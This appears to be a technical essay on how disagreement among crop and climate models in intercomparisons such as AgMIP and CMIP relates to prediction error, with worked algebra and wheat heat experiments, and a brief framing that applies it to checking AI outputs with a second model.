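# Model disagreement as a warning signal: evidence from crop and climate model intercomparisons, and its use in monitoring AI systems

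## How modellers compare models, and what disagreement could warn of

In a model intercomparison, many modelling groups run their models on the same inputs and report the same output variables. Climate scientists have run intercomparisons since the 1980s, and crop scientists have run large ones since about 2010. Together the models form a multi-model ensemble, and each model is called a member. The members' results for the same quantity, such as the wheat yield of one field in one year, usually differ, and modellers use this spread to judge how uncertain the result is. Wallach, Mearns and colleagues (2016), in *Lessons from climate modeling on the design and use of ensembles*, call the spread a measure of "our uncertainty as to how to model the system". This uncertainty is only part of the chance of being wrong, because modellers can all share the same mistaken idea of how a system works.

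The question matters for AI because deployed systems produce far more answers than people can check. An easy way to choose which ones to check is to ask a second model the same question and look for differences. The protection this gives depends on how often the two models are wrong together.

### What the models compute

A process-based crop model is a program that simulates a crop growing in a field, usually day by day. DSSAT's *Models Overview*, the introduction to a widely used family of crop models, describes the core as a set of differential equations for rates of growth and development, which the program sums in daily or hourly steps. On each simulated day, temperature moves the plant along its calendar from emergence to flowering to ripeness. The leaves catch part of the sunlight, and in a simple model the day's new plant matter is

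$$\Delta B = \varepsilon \, I \,(1 - e^{-kL}) \, \min(f_T, f_W, f_N)$$

Here $I$ is the day's usable sunlight, $L$ the leaf area above each square metre of ground, $k$ a measure of how strongly leaves block light, and $\varepsilon$ the plant matter formed per unit of light caught. The three factors $f$ lie between 0 and 1 and reduce growth when temperature, water or nitrogen is unfavourable. The program divides the new matter among roots, leaves, stems and grain, subtracts the water and nitrogen the plant took up from the amounts in the soil, and moves to the next day. Its inputs also include management choices, namely sowing date, fertiliser and irrigation. Modellers calibrate the parameters that distinguish one wheat variety from another, adjusting them until the output matches field trials.

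Two groups can follow this outline and still write different programs. One may drop $\varepsilon$ and calculate photosynthesis and respiration separately. Another may multiply the stress factors together instead of taking the smallest, as the formula above does, or let a hot day damage the grain directly as well as slow growth. These choices can change the simulated yield a great deal in a hot, dry season, but they barely affect it in a mild season with enough rain, when all the factors are near 1.

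A climate model does similar stepwise accounting for the atmosphere and, in most current versions, for the ocean, sea ice and land. It divides the globe into a grid of boxes and uses the conservation of mass, momentum and energy to compute how air, heat and moisture move between boxes over short intervals. Most clouds are smaller than a box, so modellers represent them with a parametrisation, an approximate formula that links the average cloud in a box to quantities such as the box's temperature and humidity. *Annex VII* (2021), the glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, lists the reliance on such empirical formulas among the ways climate models differ.

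### How intercomparison began, and how one works

Atmospheric scientists compared simulated weather soon after they built the first global models in the 1950s. Durack, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, trace organised comparison of climate models to 1982, when a project compared the pieces of code that calculate radiation. For clear skies, the codes differed by about 30 to 70 watts per square metre in infrared energy, while doubling the carbon dioxide in the air changes the planet's energy balance by only about 4. The disagreement proved that some of the codes were badly wrong but not which ones, and the organisers followed the comparison with a project to collect measurements.

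The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) began in 1989. Every group simulated the decade 1979–1988 with the same observed sea temperatures and sea ice, the same carbon dioxide concentration and the same solar output, and 31 groups had submitted the required monthly statistics by 1995 (Gates, Boyle and colleagues, 1998, *An Overview of the Results of the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP)*). Because the sea surface was the same for everyone, differences between two simulations could not come from the ocean. For many groups this was the first chance to run their model for longer than one simulated year. A sister project for models that also simulate the ocean, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), grew out of a workshop in October 1994 and has since reached its seventh phase. Durack and colleagues credit these projects with getting groups to open their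 output to outside scrutiny and to accept a common experimental design, without which nobody could compare the numbers directly.

Crop scientists came to this late. For more than two decades most studies of climate change and agriculture relied on a single crop model, according to Rosenzweig, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *The Agricultural Model Intercomparison and Improvement Project (AgMIP)*, partly because the field had no standard data or scenarios to run several models on. Smaller comparisons existed, but Wallach and colleagues date worldwide collaboration to the start of AgMIP in 2011. (The wheat team of AgMIP traces its own origin to a workshop in Long Beach, California, in November 2010.)

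AgMIP's wheat pilot shows the usual procedure. In *Uncertainty in simulating wheat yields under climate change*, Asseng and colleagues (2013) gave 27 wheat models data from field experiments in the Netherlands, Argentina, India and Australia. In the first round the modellers worked blind, without access to measurements of yield or crop growth. In the second they saw both and calibrated their models fully. *Simulation of winter wheat response to variable sowing dates and densities* (Dueri and colleagues, 2022) describes a later exercise with 29 wheat models and shows how extensive the shared inputs can be. Each group received the same daily temperatures, rainfall, sunlight, wind and humidity, the same soil density, acidity, organic matter and water-holding capacity, and the same starting values for soil water and nitrogen. For calibration, the groups had measurements from one season, covering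 16 combinations of sowing date and sowing density.

Agreement in the blind round deserves more weight than agreement after calibration. Once every group has fitted its model to the same measured yields, the models will tend to agree at those sites whether or not their equations are sound, so their agreement is little evidence that they will be accurate in other fields.

Common inputs let modellers attribute differences in output to the models, but an error in those inputs enters every model. If the soil data overstate how much water a field holds, all 29 models simulate a crop with too much water, and comparing them will not expose the mistake. Guan, Qin and colleagues (2026) make this point about prescribed inputs in general in *Multi-Model Ensembles in Ecosystem Modeling*. They also distinguish intercomparisons, which diagnose models against observations, from ensembles, which combine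 model outputs to make predictions, though the two often share a name. In their view, the combined prediction is only as reliable as the diagnosis behind it.

### What the members of an ensemble have in common

Not every ensemble consists of different models, and the meaning of spread depends on what the modellers varied.

In an initial-condition ensemble, modellers run one model many times from slightly different starting states. The atmosphere is chaotic, so these tiny differences grow until the runs have entirely different weather. The spread among the runs measures this internal variability, which a better model would not remove. Wallach and colleagues note that the starting state has no such special role in crop models. The corresponding exercise for crop models is to vary the inputs that are hard to know for a real field, such as soil properties, local weather and the farmer's practices.

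In a perturbed-parameter ensemble, modellers keep one set of equations and vary the parameter values. Wallach and colleagues cite a climate study that used 53 versions of one model, with experts judging the plausible range of each parameter. Such an ensemble shows how much the model's output depends on poorly known parameters. However, any process missing from the model's code is missing from all 53 versions.

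A multi-model ensemble varies the equations as well as the parameters and the habits of the groups that chose them. It is the only one of these designs in which disagreement can reveal that scientists hold different views of how the system works. Its spread is also the hardest to interpret. *Ensembles of climate simulations*, a guide from the Canadian climate research consortium Ouranos, points out that internal variability also contributes to this spread and that the ensemble cannot isolate that contribution. Some studies combine the designs, for instance by running several crop models with output from several climate models. Even then, as the IPCC glossary warns, an ensemble cannot address systematic errors, and modellers have to look for them by comparing simulations with observations.

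Most multi-model ensembles are "ensembles of opportunity", made up of models from whichever groups volunteer, provided that the models have the accepted components. They are not a random sample of the models that scientists might reasonably have built. A poor model can inflate the spread, and closely related models can give one approach too much weight. The 30 participating models listed by AgMIP's wheat team include three from the DSSAT family and four built within the Expert-N framework, and a version of the CERES wheat model appears under both. The 30 models are therefore not all independent of one another, though common ancestry need not produce similar numbers. Wallach and colleagues report that crop models with similar equations have not generally given similar results.

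### Predictions, projections and the measures of spread

Whether anyone can test a spread in model results depends on whether the models were making predictions or projections. A prediction is a statement about what will happen, such as the size of this year's harvest, which a later measurement can confirm or refute. A projection is the simulated response to an assumed scenario, such as wheat yields in 2080 if emissions stay high. Nobody can check that projection yet, and if emissions take another path, nobody will ever be able to check it directly.

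Wallach and colleagues explain that if an ensemble yields 90 per cent intervals, the truth should fall inside them 90 per cent of the time. Climate projections cannot be tested this way. Crop models allow something close to this test, because experimenters can heat a plot or enrich its air with carbon dioxide to imitate part of a future climate. AgMIP has separate tracks of work for past seasons with measurements and for future scenarios. Evidence on whether spread tracks error therefore has to come from predictions, simulations of past seasons and field experiments, and applying it to projections is a further inference.

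Modellers express spread in several ways, and a small invented example shows how they differ. Suppose that five models simulate yields of 5.0, 6.0, 6.5, 7.0 and 8.0 tonnes per hectare for one field. The ensemble mean and the ensemble median are both 6.5. The standard deviation,

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2},$$

where $x_i$ is the yield from model $i$ and $\bar{x}$ the mean of all $n$ models, comes to 1.1 tonnes. The coefficient of variation divides this by the mean and comes to 17 per cent. The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values, is 1.0 tonne. For a simulated change, modellers often report the share of models that agree on its sign: if the five models give yield changes of −12, −8, −5, −1 and +3 per cent under warming, 80 per cent of them agree on a loss.

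These measures can give different results for the same case. If a drought cut every model's yield by 4 tonnes, the standard deviation would stay at 1.1 tonnes, but the mean would fall to 2.5 tonnes and the coefficient of variation would more than double, to 45 per cent. Unfamiliar conditions often cut yields, so modellers need to check whether a rising coefficient of variation only reflects a lower mean before they treat it as growing disagreement. The interquartile range does not show how far out the extreme models lie. Agreement on sign does not take size into account, so models that predict losses of 1 per cent and 40 per cent count as agreeing.

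### Two claims and four outcomes

People who treat disagreement as a warning may mean either that models disagree when conditions are unfamiliar or that they disagree when the prediction is wrong. Conditions are unfamiliar when the inputs are unlike those the groups used to develop and calibrate their models.

Disagreement could plausibly signal unfamiliar conditions because calibration makes models agree more closely where data exist, while beyond the data each model follows its own equations. A researcher can test this just by changing the inputs and seeing how the spread between models changes. The claim that disagreement signals error is harder to test because it requires a measured outcome for every case. The test should also check whether the number a user acts on, often the ensemble median, is far from the truth, because whenever two models give different yields for the same field,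 at least one of them must be wrong.

Disagreement among models can reflect unusual conditions without indicating an error in their median. In a record heatwave, the models' predictions may vary widely while their median matches the measured yield. Models can also agree closely when they are all wrong. Rosenzweig and colleagues note that most crop models leave out pests and diseases. If rust, a fungal disease, destroyed a third of the wheat in a season of average weather, the inputs would look normal and the models would agree closely, but every one of them would overestimate the harvest.

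An alarm based on disagreement has four possible outcomes. The table gives each an invented count, for 1,000 predictions of which 100 are wrong.

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Models agree** | 810: no alarm, and none needed | 40: no alarm, error passes |
| **Models disagree** | 90: false alarm | 60: useful alarm |

False alarms waste time, because somebody has to examine 90 sound predictions. The alarm fails when two models agree on a wrong answer, which is called false agreement. In a larger ensemble, the same failure comes from shared error, the part of the error that all members have in common. Guan and colleagues warn that a poorly designed ensemble can create "a false sense of confidence", and the table shows how this could happen. Fewer than 5 per cent of the 850 predictions on which the models agree are wrong, compared with 10 per cent of all predictions.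 A user could fairly find that reassuring, but those 850 predictions include 40 of the 100 errors, all unflagged.

For numerical predictions, these counts also depend on how much spread the user treats as disagreement and how large a miss the user treats as wrong. Asseng and colleagues set their tolerance for a simulated yield at 13.5 per cent because that was the average coefficient of variation in more than 300 wheat field experiments. Lowering the threshold for disagreement catches more errors but raises more false alarms. It cannot catch the error in the rust year if all the models return nearly the same yield, because there is almost no spread to detect.

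## What spread measures and what it leaves out

Modellers can calculate the spread among their models before the harvest, but they learn the error only afterwards. A short piece of algebra connects the two.

### How spread and error are related

Suppose that $n$ models simulate the yield of one field. Model $i$ gives $x_i$, the ensemble mean is $\bar{x}$ and the true yield is $y$. Each model's error is its distance from the ensemble mean plus the distance of the ensemble mean from the truth:

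$$x_i - y = (x_i - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x} - y)$$

Square both sides and average over the models. The cross term is $2(\bar{x}-y)$ times the average of $(x_i-\bar{x})$, and it vanishes because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. This leaves

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-y)^2 = (\bar{x}-y)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The members' average squared error equals the squared error of the ensemble mean plus the variance among the members. This holds for any set of numbers, however the groups built their models. (The variance here has $n$ in the denominator, where the standard deviation defined earlier had $n-1$.)

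Two invented seasons show what the identity implies. Yields are in tonnes per hectare.

| | Ordinary season | Unfamiliar season |
|---|---|---|
| True yield | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Simulated yields | 6.0, 6.8, 7.2, 8.0 | 6.0, 6.2, 6.4, 6.6 |
| Ensemble mean | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Squared error of the mean | 0 | 5.29 |
| Variance among members | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Members' average squared error | 0.52 | 5.34 |

In the ordinary season the models err in opposite directions, so their errors cancel in the mean. In the unfamiliar season all four overestimate the yield by 2.0 to 2.6 tonnes. Their mean is 2.3 tonnes too high, and disagreement accounts for only 1 per cent of the average squared error. The standard deviation of the forecasts is 0.72 tonnes in the ordinary season and 0.22 tonnes in the unfamiliar one, so a modeller who compared the two before harvest would have put more trust in the less accurate forecast.

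Spread alone sets a minimum for the models' average error. Their average squared error equals the variance among them plus the squared error of the ensemble mean, so it is at least as large as the variance. If two models' harvest predictions differ by 2 tonnes, at least one is off by 1 tonne or more, whatever the actual harvest. But the variance doesn't limit the error of the ensemble mean, which could be zero or very large, so models that agree closely can all be badly wrong.

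The identity also explains why ensemble means tend to look good in comparisons. The squared error of the mean is lower than the members' average squared error by exactly the variance of their predictions. The more the models disagree, the more the mean improves on a typical member, even when the mean itself is poor.

In *Estimating model prediction error*, Wallach, Thorburn and colleagues (2016) use a version of this result to estimate how wrong a crop prediction is likely to be. They add a squared bias to a model variance. Modellers estimate the bias from past cases with measurements. The variance comes from simulations of the case at hand with different equations, inputs and parameters, and requires no measurements. They prefer this sum to an average of one model's past errors because it is specific to each prediction. However, only the variance is specific, since the bias is an average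 over past cases. If every past season had resembled the ordinary one in the table, the estimated bias would be zero, and the method would give a typical error of 0.22 tonnes for the unfamiliar season, a tenth of the actual error.

### Which parts of the error the models share

Wallach, Martre and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-model ensembles improve predictions of crop-environment-management interactions*, measured how much of the error of real wheat models is common to all of them. They define an environment as a combination of physical conditions and management, such as one site in one season with one sowing date. The error of model $i$ in environment $j$, meaning the observed value minus the simulated one, is

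$$e_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_{ij}$$

This random-effects model treats the wheat models as random draws from a large population of possible models, and the environments as random draws from a population of environments. Every term except the constant $\mu$ has a mean of zero and its own variance.

| Term | Meaning | Does it add to the spread? |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu$, overall bias | Average error over all models and environments | No |
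| $\alpha_i$, model effect | Tendency of one model to simulate too much or too little everywhere | Yes |
| $\beta_j$, environment effect | Further error that all models have in common in one environment | No |
| $\gamma_{ij}$, interaction | Further error of one model in one environment | Yes |

In any one environment, every model's error includes the same shared error, $\mu + \beta_j$. Subtracting the ensemble mean from each simulated value removes it, so it cannot affect the spread, however large it is. The expected variance among members, calculated with divisor $n-1$, is $\sigma_\alpha^2 + \sigma_\gamma^2$.

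In the unfamiliar season above, the shared error is −2.3 tonnes. Its split between bias and environment effect depends on which other seasons the modeller includes. If the modeller averages over only the two seasons, the bias is −1.15 tonnes and the environment effect in the unfamiliar season is also −1.15 tonnes. With 99 ordinary seasons and one unfamiliar one, the bias is only −0.02 tonnes, and the environment effect accounts for nearly all of the error in the unfamiliar season. A small average bias is therefore not evidence that the shared error is small in a rare season.

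The data came from five studies, in which the same 25 wheat models simulated 81 environments in total. The first was AgMIP's four-site wheat pilot. In the second, in Arizona, researchers varied the sowing date and heated some plots, so that average growing-season temperatures ranged from 15.0 to 33.4°C. The third covered six hot sites around the world. In the fourth, researchers exposed wheat in outdoor chambers to 38°C for four hours on two or four days while the grain was filling. In the fifth, they raised the carbon dioxide around the crop from 385 to 550 parts per million. The models simulated yield, grain protein, total above-ground plant matter and maximum leaf area. Not every study measured all four, which left 17 combinations of data set and output.

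Wallach, Martre and colleagues found that squared bias was usually much smaller than any of the three variances. The largest variance differed between cases. It was the model effect for leaf area in the heat-shock chambers, the interaction for protein in Arizona, and the environment effect for plant matter in the carbon dioxide experiment. So most of the error would have appeared as spread in some cases, while in others the largest component would not have contributed to the spread at all.

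Random error in a measured yield shifts the apparent error of all 25 models equally, so it is counted as part of the environment effect and makes the models' shared errors look larger than they are. Calibration may have had the opposite effect. The groups had received some measurements to calibrate their models, and Wallach, Martre and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the small bias. The bias could be larger where models cannot be calibrated.

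Even the part of the error that appears as spread may not reflect different ideas about how wheat grows. In *Why is there so much variability in crop multi-model studies?*, Wallach, Palosuo and colleagues (2025) re-examined three studies of when wheat reaches its growth stages. Some groups had used the same model, with the same equations, but got different dates because they chose different default parameters and calibrated differently. On average, such choices contributed more than twice as much variance as differences between equations. Comparing each group's usual calibration with a common procedure gave a very similar result.

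If all groups adopted that procedure, the spread would probably fall, but that alone would not make the ensemble mean more accurate. Wallach, Martre and colleagues point out that making models more alike without improving them reduces the variance of the model effect but leaves the shared error unchanged.

### The error that remains after adding models

Averaging over $n$ models reduces the parts of the error that differ between models. The error of the ensemble mean in environment $j$ is

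$$\mu + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \alpha_i + \beta_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \gamma_{ij}$$

If the effects are uncorrelated, the cross terms vanish on squaring and averaging over environments and possible ensembles. The average of $n$ uncorrelated terms has one $n$th of their variance, so the expected squared error is

$$\mu^2 + \sigma_\beta^2 + \frac{\sigma_\alpha^2 + \sigma_\gamma^2}{n}$$

Using two models instead of one halves the last term, and using five cuts it by 80 per cent. With infinitely many models, the last term vanishes, leaving the squared bias plus the variance of the environment effect, $\mu^2 + \sigma_\beta^2$.

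The abstract of the 2018 article gives a different minimum, squared bias plus interaction variance. This must be a slip, because the interaction variance is divided by $n$ and goes to zero, and the article's equations and discussion both have the environment variance instead. The difference matters when spread is read as a warning. Interaction widens the spread, so if the interaction variance remained after averaging, a large remaining error would come with visible disagreement. But the error that remains is squared bias plus environment variance, and both of these cancel out of the spread.

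This remainder was often large. For yield, the ensemble median beat all 25 individual models in three of the five data sets, and only a few models did better in the other two. Yet in a little over a third of the 17 combinations, the ensemble mean and median were both less accurate than a constant prediction of the observed average. At the hot sites, every model and the ensemble predicted yield less accurately than this constant, so an ensemble can be the best predictor available and still be of little use.

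Guan and colleagues divide the error of an ensemble mean into bias, covariance and variance. If the models' errors all vary by the same amount $\sigma$ around their biases, and every pair has the same correlation $r$, their formula becomes

$$\bar{b}^2 + r\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-r)\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\bar{b}$ is the average of the models' biases. The covariance term $r\sigma^2$ corresponds to the environment variance, and more models do not reduce it. The treatment of a model's persistent tendency to simulate too much or too little is different. Guan and colleagues count it as that model's bias, and it enters the first term, where it may cancel against the biases of others. Wallach, Martre and colleagues treat it as a random draw whose contribution shrinks as $n$ grows.

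Guan and colleagues also link each term to its causes. Errors in shared inputs add mainly to the covariance, and also to the bias if the inputs are consistently too high or too low. Parameter choices affect the variance and the bias. Equations can add to all three, depending on whether the groups made the same simplification or different ones. In the study's simulated ensembles, drawn from 50 candidate models, adding models reduced the error quickly when the correlation was zero but much less when it was 0.75.

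Leaving bias aside, the same formula shows how many independent models an ensemble is worth. The average of $n$ errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and pairwise correlation $r$ has variance $\sigma^2[1+(n-1)r]/n$, while the average of $m$ uncorrelated errors has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With an assumed error correlation of $r = 0.3$, the 27 models in the AgMIP wheat pilot are equivalent to about 3 independent models ($27/8.8$). Doubling the ensemble to 54 models would raise this only to 3.2, and adding more models could not raise it above $1/r$, which is 3.3.

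| Error correlation | 2 models | 5 models | 27 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 27.0 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Correlation also reduces the spread itself, because the expected variance among members is only $(1-r)\sigma^2$. A user who treated the 27 models as independent would therefore start with too small a variance and then divide it by 27 instead of 3. At $r = 0.3$, this would underestimate the typical error of the ensemble mean by a factor of about 3.5. The value 0.3 is only illustrative, and researchers have to measure the correlation between real models against observations.

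### Two views of what an ensemble samples

The size of the error a user should expect from a given spread depends on how the models relate to the truth. In 2016, Wallach, Mearns and colleagues described two hypotheses about this relationship from climate science that crop modellers had not yet taken up.

Under the "truth plus error" hypothesis, each model's output is the truth plus its own error, and the errors average to zero over the population of models. If the errors are also independent and have a standard deviation of $s$ in a given case, the typical error of the mean of $n$ models is $s/\sqrt{n}$. With 27 models and a spread of 1.1 tonnes, that is 0.2 tonnes. Adding models would bring the mean arbitrarily close to the truth, and the spread would be much larger than the mean's error.

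Under the "indistinguishable" hypothesis, the truth and the models are all draws from the same distribution, so nobody could pick out the true yield from a list of simulated ones. The truth is then typically as far from the centre of the distribution as a model is. The mean of $n$ models has a typical error of $s\sqrt{1+1/n}$, or 1.1 tonnes for the same 27 models, which is almost exactly the spread. The errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, because both include the distance from the centre to the truth. Averaging even an unlimited number of models therefore reduces the error only as much as averaging two models with independent errors would.

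If $s$ varies from case to case, both hypotheses predict that cases with more spread will have larger errors on average. They differ in how large they predict those errors will be, which modellers can test by comparing spread with error over many past cases. The wheat results do not fit "truth plus error" well, because that hypothesis allows no environment effect apart from measurement error. "Indistinguishable" implies that the environment variance equals the variance among the members, but the wheat studies found that the relative size of the terms varied across data sets and outputs.

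The random-effects model fitted to those studies assumes that the interaction has the same variance in every environment and is uncorrelated with the environment effect. Under these assumptions, spread would be about the same everywhere, apart from chance, and would not indicate where the shared error was large. But the assumptions make the model easy to fit, and the studies did not set out to test them.

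The assumption could plausibly fail if the models all underestimate the same effect, but by different amounts. For example, heat might destroy part of a 7-tonne crop while four models simulate only 10, 20, 40 and 50 per cent of the real loss. If the loss is 1 tonne, the ensemble mean is 0.7 tonnes too high and the standard deviation among the models is 0.16 tonnes. If the loss is 3 tonnes, the error is 2.1 tonnes and the standard deviation is 0.47 tonnes, so disagreement grows in proportion to error. Such an ensemble would be badly under-dispersed, meaning that its spread is too small for its error, but its spread would still correctly rank the seasons from safest to most dangerous. The general form of the formula in Guan and colleagues allows for this, because one disturbance can move some models further than others.

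Only data can show whether real models behave like the four in this heat example or the four in the earlier table, and the answer may differ between crops, regions and kinds of stress.

### Widening the spread to allow for shared errors

When modellers suspect that an ensemble is under-dispersed, they can widen its range by calculation. Jewson and Hawkins (2009), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, worked out by how much. They suspected that the climate models of the time were too much alike, since modelling groups had shared methods and results for years. They assumed that the models' temperatures for a future year are draws from a normal distribution of possible temperatures, and that every pair of draws has the same correlation $r$. The most likely value for the variance of that distribution is then

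$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}{n(1-r)}$$

The estimated variance is the ordinary variance among the models divided by $1-r$, which corrects for correlated draws lying closer together than independent ones. At $r = 0.5$ the estimate is twice the ordinary variance, and at $r = 0.75$ it is four times the ordinary variance, which doubles the width of the range. As $r$ approaches 1, the estimate grows without limit, because models that all copy one another provide no information about the width of the distribution.

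This $r$ describes how closely the models cluster within the range of possible outcomes, and it differs from the error correlation in the effective-number formula. Setting $r$ to zero gives the "indistinguishable" hypothesis, under which the models' errors already have a correlation of 0.5.

Jewson and Hawkins applied the formula to 15 models' projections of British temperatures in the 21st century, with $r$ at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. They also tried a version that widens only the differences between models and leaves internal variability alone, since the random weather in one model is unrelated to that in another. This version gave a narrower range. They did not know which value of $r$ was right and thought it might be as high as 0.99.

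To estimate the correlation, Jewson and Hawkins proposed tuning each model only to data up to 1980, running it forward to 2010 and comparing the results with measurements, then repeating this with cutoffs every five years until 2005. This would provide just four tests of forecasts 15 years ahead, so the estimates would be very poor. They concede that their choice of correlation is as arbitrary as the widening of the spread it replaced.

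A single correction can work if the ratio of error to spread stays about the same from case to case. In the heat example, $r = 0.95$ would make the standard deviation match the error at every level of damage. No single correction works for the two seasons in the earlier table. Raising the standard deviation in the unfamiliar season from 0.22 tonnes to the actual error of 2.3 would require an $r$ of about 0.99. The same value would give the ordinary season a standard deviation of more than 7 tonnes on a 7-tonne crop, although that forecast was exactly right. The correction also would not help a user decide which forecast to check, because it multiplies every spread by the same factor, so the ordinary season would still look riskier.

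## Crop experiments in which disagreement grew as conditions became unfamiliar

The spread in models' predictions is useful as a warning only if it is wider in some cases than in others. Among wheat models it varies a great deal, and heat widens it more than anything else researchers have tested.

### Heat, carbon dioxide and rainfall in the wheat pilot

After the 27 models in AgMIP's wheat pilot had simulated the measured harvests, Asseng and colleagues ran them with temperatures raised by 3 and 6°C and carbon dioxide concentrations raised from 360 to 540 and 720 parts per million. They averaged the simulated yields over 30 years of weather and expressed the results as percentage changes in yield, which stops the spread between models from widening merely because the average yield falls.

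| Change in climate | Effect on the spread |
|---|---|
| More carbon dioxide, no warming | Half of the models stayed within 20% of the median response. The spread grew mostly at the low-yielding Australian site. |
| Warming, especially by more than 3°C | The middle half of the models reached 20 to 40% to either side of the median response. |
| More or less rain | Yields changed, but their spread hardly did. |

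The difference arises partly because warming affects more of the processes in a crop model than carbon dioxide does. The modellers also had better data on carbon dioxide. Several groups had already improved their models using results from experiments that release the gas over open fields. In such experiments, an extra 180 parts per million raised wheat yields by 8 to 26 per cent, and most of the simulated responses fell within that range. No group had tested its model against a crop grown in high carbon dioxide and high temperatures together.

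The spread therefore grew where the models' equations differed and no common data constrained them, not with every departure from the present climate. A changed rainfall pattern can be as unfamiliar as a heatwave, but a user who watched only the spread would have missed the change in rainfall.

Asseng and colleagues also ran 26 of the crop models with output from 16 climate models for the middle of this century. The choice of crop model contributed more to the spread in yields than the choice of climate model. In perturbed-parameter ensembles, which vary a single crop model's parameters but not its equations, the choice of climate model tends to contribute more than the choice of parameters.

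### Tests against wheat grown in the heat

The pilot had no harvests from a warmer climate to compare with the simulations. *Rising temperatures reduce global wheat production* (Asseng, Ewert, Martre and colleagues, 2015) used harvests from the Arizona trial described earlier. Infrared heaters warmed some of the plots by only 1.3°C in the daytime and 2.7°C at night, so most of the trial's wide temperature range came from sowing the same spring wheat about every six weeks for two years. The plots had ample water and fertiliser, which left temperature as the main influence on yield.

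Maiorano, Martre and colleagues (2017), in *Crop model improvement reduces the uncertainty of the response to temperature*, report that the 30 participating models' main weaknesses in simulating growth stages, plant matter and yield appeared when the season's average temperature exceeded 22°C. At 29°C and above, the only models that reproduced the loss of yield were the few in which heat made the leaves die early. In the 15 models that Maiorano and colleagues went on to study, most of the disagreement about yield came from seasons above 24°C.

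*The uncertainty of crop yield projections is reduced by improved temperature response* (Wang, Martre and colleagues, 2017) compared 29 models with the same trial. The models' predictions of when the wheat would flower and ripen agreed most closely near 20°C, where they also matched the observed dates well. In both cooler and hotter seasons, as the temperature left the familiar range, the predictions differed more from one another and from the observations, which supports both claims about disagreement.

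However, the errors did not cancel. Above 25°C, 20 of the 29 models predicted that the wheat would ripen later than it did, so the median prediction was also too late. Here disagreement was a correct warning of an error in the median, the number a user would act on, even though many of the models erred in the same direction.

### Why models that agree at 20°C separate at 34°C

A crop model needs a rule for how fast the plant develops at each temperature. Wang and colleagues sorted the rules in the 29 models into four types. In the simplest, development speeds up with temperature without limit. In the second, the rate rises up to an optimal temperature and then stays constant. In the other two, the rate falls above the optimum and reaches zero at some maximum temperature, but one has a single optimal temperature and the other has a range.

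An invented example shows why we cannot tell which rule is right using only data from ordinary seasons. The numbers are development rates relative to the rate at 20°C.

| Temperature | Rate rises without limit | Rate constant above 25°C | Rate falls above 25°C, to zero at 40°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15°C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 20°C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25°C | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 30°C | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
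| 34°C | 1.70 | 1.25 | 0.50 |

All three rules fit field trials at up to 25°C equally well, but at 34°C the first model's crop develops more than three times as fast as the third's. A crop that develops faster has less time to catch sunlight and fill its grain, so models that predict different development times also predict different yields.

Wang and colleagues tested how much of the real spread comes from such rules by putting 20 combinations of temperature functions, for development and for growth, into two models and leaving the rest of the code unchanged. In the Arizona trial, changing the functions produced a range of yields 52 per cent as wide as the whole ensemble's in the model APSIM, and 64 per cent as wide in SiriusQuality. At hot sites in other countries, the figures were 65 and 78 per cent. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because changing only the temperature functions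 in a single program reproduced more than half of the disagreement among 29 programs. The functions also contain parameters, such as the optimum temperature, so the result is consistent with the finding that parameter choices and calibration cause much of the spread in simulated growth stages.

Models can also agree on yield under ordinary conditions because the errors within each model offset each other. Martre, Wallach and colleagues (2015), in *Multimodel ensembles of wheat growth*, checked the pilot's 27 models against measurements taken during the season, such as leaf area, plant matter, nitrogen and soil water. A model's error in final yield had little to do with its errors in these quantities, and most of the models that got the yield right had not accurately simulated the growth leading up to it. For example, a model might simulate too many leaves but too little growth per leaf. Its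 yield would be right in a normal year, but if heat killed the leaves early, the two errors may no longer cancel.

When Martre and colleagues considered all the measured quantities together, the ensemble mean and median were more accurate than any single model. Adding models reduced the error of both, but adding more than ten hardly helped.

### How calibration narrows the spread

If calibration keeps models' results similar in familiar conditions, giving the modelling groups more data should reduce their disagreement. *Can Crop Models Identify Critical Gaps in Genetics, Environment, and Management Interactions?* (Stöckle and Kemanian, 2020), a review of AgMIP's comparisons, reports that it did for maize and rice. For maize, 23 models simulated yields at four sites in France, the United States, Brazil and Tanzania, first with little information for calibration and then with full information.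 The interquartile range of simulated yields shrank from 2 to 4 tonnes per hectare to about 1 tonne.

The extra data improved the individual maize models and made them agree, but the ensemble mean was close to the mean measured yield in both rounds. Anyone who took the wide spread in the first round as a sign that the mean was wrong would have raised a false alarm.

The 13 rice models, tested in the Philippines, India, China and Japan, predicted yields that differed by up to a factor of two when the groups had little calibration data. More data reduced the differences, though no single model was reliable at every site and in every year. The ensemble mean came within about 5 per cent of the measured yields, while every individual model was off by at least 10 per cent. For both crops, as for wheat, the spread increased again when the modellers changed temperature and carbon dioxide from present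 levels. Stöckle and Kemanian saw this increase as a warning about the models' limits.

Crop models that fit present yields well can still disagree about how yields will respond to a different climate. Asseng and colleagues simulated a late-century scenario with high emissions and found a coefficient of variation of 20 to 30 per cent among the yield responses of models run without the measured yields. Full calibration lowered it by only 2 to 7 per cent. When they kept the half of the models with the smallest errors across all four sites, it rose by about 2 per cent. Selecting models reduced it only when they chose the best half separately for each site.

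### What happened when modellers improved the heat response

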